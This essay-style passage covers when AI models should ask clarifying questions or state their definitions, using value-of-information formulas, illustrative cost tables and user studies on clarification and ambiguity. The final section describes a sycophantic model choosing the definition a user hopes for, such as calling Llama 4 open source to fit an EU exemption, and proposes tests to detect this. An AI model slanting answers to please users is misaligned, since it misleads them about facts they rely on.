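As a simple rule, a model should ask the user which definition they mean when the chance of a wrong reading, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, is greater than the inconvenience of asking. Otherwise the model should answer, and state its definition if another acceptable definition would change the answer.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a formal version. The assistant assigns a probability *b*(θ) to each thing θ that the user might mean, and a utility *U*(θ, *a*) to each action *a* it could take if the user means θ. The value of acting immediately is the expected utility of the best action:

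*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

For each possible reply *y* to a question *q*, the assistant works out its updated beliefs, *b*ᵧ, and the value of acting on them. The value of the question is the average improvement:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

The assistant asks question *q* when VoI(*q*) is greater than *c*, the loss from asking it. The simple rule is a special case. Suppose the assistant's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess results in a loss of *L*, and a right one results in no loss. Acting immediately has an expected value of −*pL*. If the question always reveals what the user meant, acting afterwards has a value of 0, so the value of the question is *pL*, and the assistant should ask when *pL* > *c*.

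Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. Its main advantage is that it considers how much a wrong answer would matter, whereas a fixed rule, such as asking the user a question whenever confidence is below 90 per cent, applies the same threshold to a guess about an animal and a guess about a disease.

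The simple rule compares asking only with a silent guess. If the model names its definition, some users will notice that they meant something else and correct it. Let *d* be the share of wrong readings that users catch in this way, *k* the cost of a correction, and *n* the cost of reading the extra words. The expected costs are then:

- *pL* for an answer that doesn't name its definition
- *n* + *p*[(1 − *d*)*L* + *dk*] for an answer that does
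- *c* for a question that always reveals the right reading

The next table uses invented numbers, in minutes of the user's time. In this example, a question and a correction each take half a minute, the extra words take three seconds to read, and users catch 90 per cent of wrong readings when the answer names its definition.

| Situation (illustrative) | Chance of a wrong reading | Cost of a wrong reading | Unstated choice | Named definition | Question |
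|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious reading, little at stake | 1% | 2 | **0.02** | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Curious reader | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | **0.18** | 0.5 |
| Programmer choosing a model | 20% | 10 | 2 | **0.34** | 0.5 |
| European company checking the exemption | 20% | 600 | 120 | 12.1 | **0.5** |

Under the simple rule, the model should ask the programmer which definition to use, because 20 per cent of 10 minutes is more than half a minute. But naming the definition in the answer uses even less of the programmer's time. The rule therefore works better if the "chance of a wrong reading" means the chance that remains after the answer has named its definition. With these numbers, and a 20 per cent chance of a wrong reading, asking is best only when a mistake would waste more than 18 minutes.

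Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison. They tested it on ambiguous questions from the collection that Li and colleagues started, with a language model playing the user, both with and without letting the user correct the assistant's first answer. Allowing corrections reduced the total clarification their assistant needed, counting both questions and corrections, but increased it for every other method. Assistants that reasoned for longer didn't ask more questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, any reasoning effort above low led to very few clarifications.

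A simulated user has an exact goal to compare the answer with. But the official planning Jakarta's water supply might accept 42 million without checking it, which would make *d* much lower than 90 per cent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that their method also worked with an inattentive simulated user, but they list tests with real people as a next step.

A bigger problem is that someone has to list what the user might mean. Dong and colleagues' method starts from a given list, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues rely on a language model to propose the possibilities. If the list contains only one definition of a disputed word, the assistant will treat the chance of misreading that word as zero, so it will answer if it follows the formula. The experiments on missing definitions suggest that a model writing its own list would often make this mistake with familiar words. A developer can help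 by giving the model a list of definitions for important words in its field, with each definition's issuing body and purpose.

### What clarifying questions do to users

People seem to like clarifying questions, at least when they ask about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 people who brought their own health questions. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before it answered, and one said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

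The second study put the questions inside longer answers, either at the end or in the middle. Only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. The final study put the questions in one column and the answer so far in another. Its 130 participants rated this assistant as more helpful and better tailored to them than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The layout and the model's behaviour both changed, so the study can't show which mattered more. Still, a model that asks which country's law applies should put the question where the user will notice it.

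But satisfaction is an imperfect guide, because a question can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered two clarifying questions first. Everyone received three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. In one task, the user needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their preference, but recommended an installation that would take two weeks.

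| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also accepted more mistakes. They accepted more correct replies too, which was partly reasonable because the replies followed the preferences they had just given. They identified the planted mistake 30 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the others, but this difference could be chance.

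Among people who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a reply when its mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was elsewhere. Some of that gap may reflect taste, because only the parts covered by questions followed the user's preferences. But taste doesn't readily explain why people also identified the mistake less often in the parts covered by questions, in 23 per cent of cases compared with 37 per cent elsewhere.

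Zheng and colleagues didn't test definitions, but the same risk could arise with them. Suppose a model asks a company whether it is interested in the EU exemption, the company says yes, and the model then applies the Open Source Initiative's definition anyway. Having just discussed the exemption, the company may assume that the answer is about it. So a model should name the definition it used in its answer, even if it has already asked a question. Asking also has a bigger downside than the half-minute in the table if it makes people check less.

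Missing context can also distort tests of models. Malaviya and colleagues asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When neither the models nor the judges had information about the user, Gemini won 49 per cent of the comparisons and GPT-4o won 40 per cent. When both received details such as the user's budget or expertise, GPT-4o won 53 per cent and Gemini 33 per cent. Gemini stayed ahead when only the judges had the details, so the reversal seems to come from how well each model used them. A developer who tests models only on questions without context could choose the one that is worse at adapting to a stated purpose.

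### Why models rarely mention other meanings

Models tend to answer ambiguous questions directly. Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer questions and, separately, to judge whether those questions were ambiguous. Most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions. But when asked for an answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5 per cent of their replies. Giving the models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask.

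Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and suspect that training rewards direct answers. "Knowing" somewhat overstates the models' ability, because many of them also labelled many unambiguous questions ambiguous. If they had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would have bothered users constantly. The models were also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest, but the newer agents described earlier still seldom asked for clarification unless told to.

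Compared with people, models too often explained ambiguity by saying that several people or things share a name. They too rarely mentioned scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. A disagreement about where a city ends is much closer to a question of scope than to a shared name, so definitional disagreements may be among the ambiguities that models are worst at noticing.

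Asking a model for simple language makes it less likely to show that a word has several meanings. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English words with several meanings, such as "bat". They counted a definition as complete if it covered every meaning, indicated that there were others, or asked for context. With an ordinary request, between 69 and 84 per cent of the definitions were complete. This fell to between 22 and 44 per cent with a request for simple language, and to between 1 and 16 per cent with "Explain like I am 5 years old".

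Leaving out the baseball bat is often sensible when explaining "bat" to a small child. But adults also ask for a five-year-old's explanation when a subject is unfamiliar, and they are the readers least likely to know that another meaning exists. A reminder that some words have more than one meaning raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on these requests by 51 percentage points, but it lowered GPT-4o mini's score on ordinary requests by 17 points. Further training on just 116 pairs of better and worse definitions improved a small Llama model on all three kinds of request.

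Ellinger and colleagues tested separate meanings of a word, not competing definitions of one category. The experiment would be worth repeating with words such as "city" and "open source". A simple answer can include the definition, because "Jakarta is the biggest if you count all the crowded places joined to it" is no harder to understand than "Jakarta is the biggest".

### Which definitions belong in the answer?

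A model that lists definitions has to leave some out. Otherwise a company or a fringe group could get its own usage recognized just by publishing it. Requiring that people actually use a definition excludes one that somebody has just made up, but Meta's use of "open source" easily meets that requirement.

The dispute over laboratory-grown diamonds showed that an author's interest in the outcome isn't a good reason to exclude a definition. It is more useful to ask whether other people can apply it. Outsiders can check the conditions in the Open Source Initiative's definition, but Meta has published no test for deciding which other models qualify. An answer can therefore say "Meta calls it open source", which reports a fact about Meta. "It is open source by Meta's definition" would imply that there is a standard and that the model has met it.

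A model can avoid false balance by saying how widely people accept each definition, and it doesn't have to give them all equal space. For example, it can say that most programmers accept the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source software, or that a government has abandoned its old definition of torture. Readers can check such statements, so the model can make them without deciding which definition is morally better. When the dispute is moral, the model should also describe each side's reasons.

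Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest giving users some control over this, for example through a switch between a chatbot's best guess and a display of alternatives. For organisations that use models to apply a policy, they describe a system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same rule. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who wrote the policy. Like He and colleagues, they want to use disagreement to find unclear wording, but in this system people make the decision. This would work well for a school library with a few hundred borderline books, but less well for a chatbot that has to reply in seconds.

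None of these measures stops a model from picking the definition that the user would like. Suppose the founder of a start-up in Paris writes, "Llama 4 is open source, so the exemption covers it, right?" The founder clearly hopes for a yes, which only Meta's usage of the term supports. A model trained to please might treat that usage as the most natural reading. Asking which definition the founder means wouldn't prevent this, because the founder could choose Meta's. The ability to correct an answer could also be a weakness if the model treats every objection as evidence that it misunderstood the question.

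A model can reasonably change its definition to suit a user's purpose, but not to give the answer the user hopes for. The founder wants to find out whether an EU exemption applies, so the model should use the EU's conditions. Developers can test whether a user's hopes affect the definition by asking the same question for the same purpose, once as a user who wants a yes and once as a user who wants a no. If the model switches definitions, it is following the user's wishes. The switch is much easier to detect when the model states its definition in each answer, because a change from "yes" to "no" could also come from a change in the facts the model relied on.
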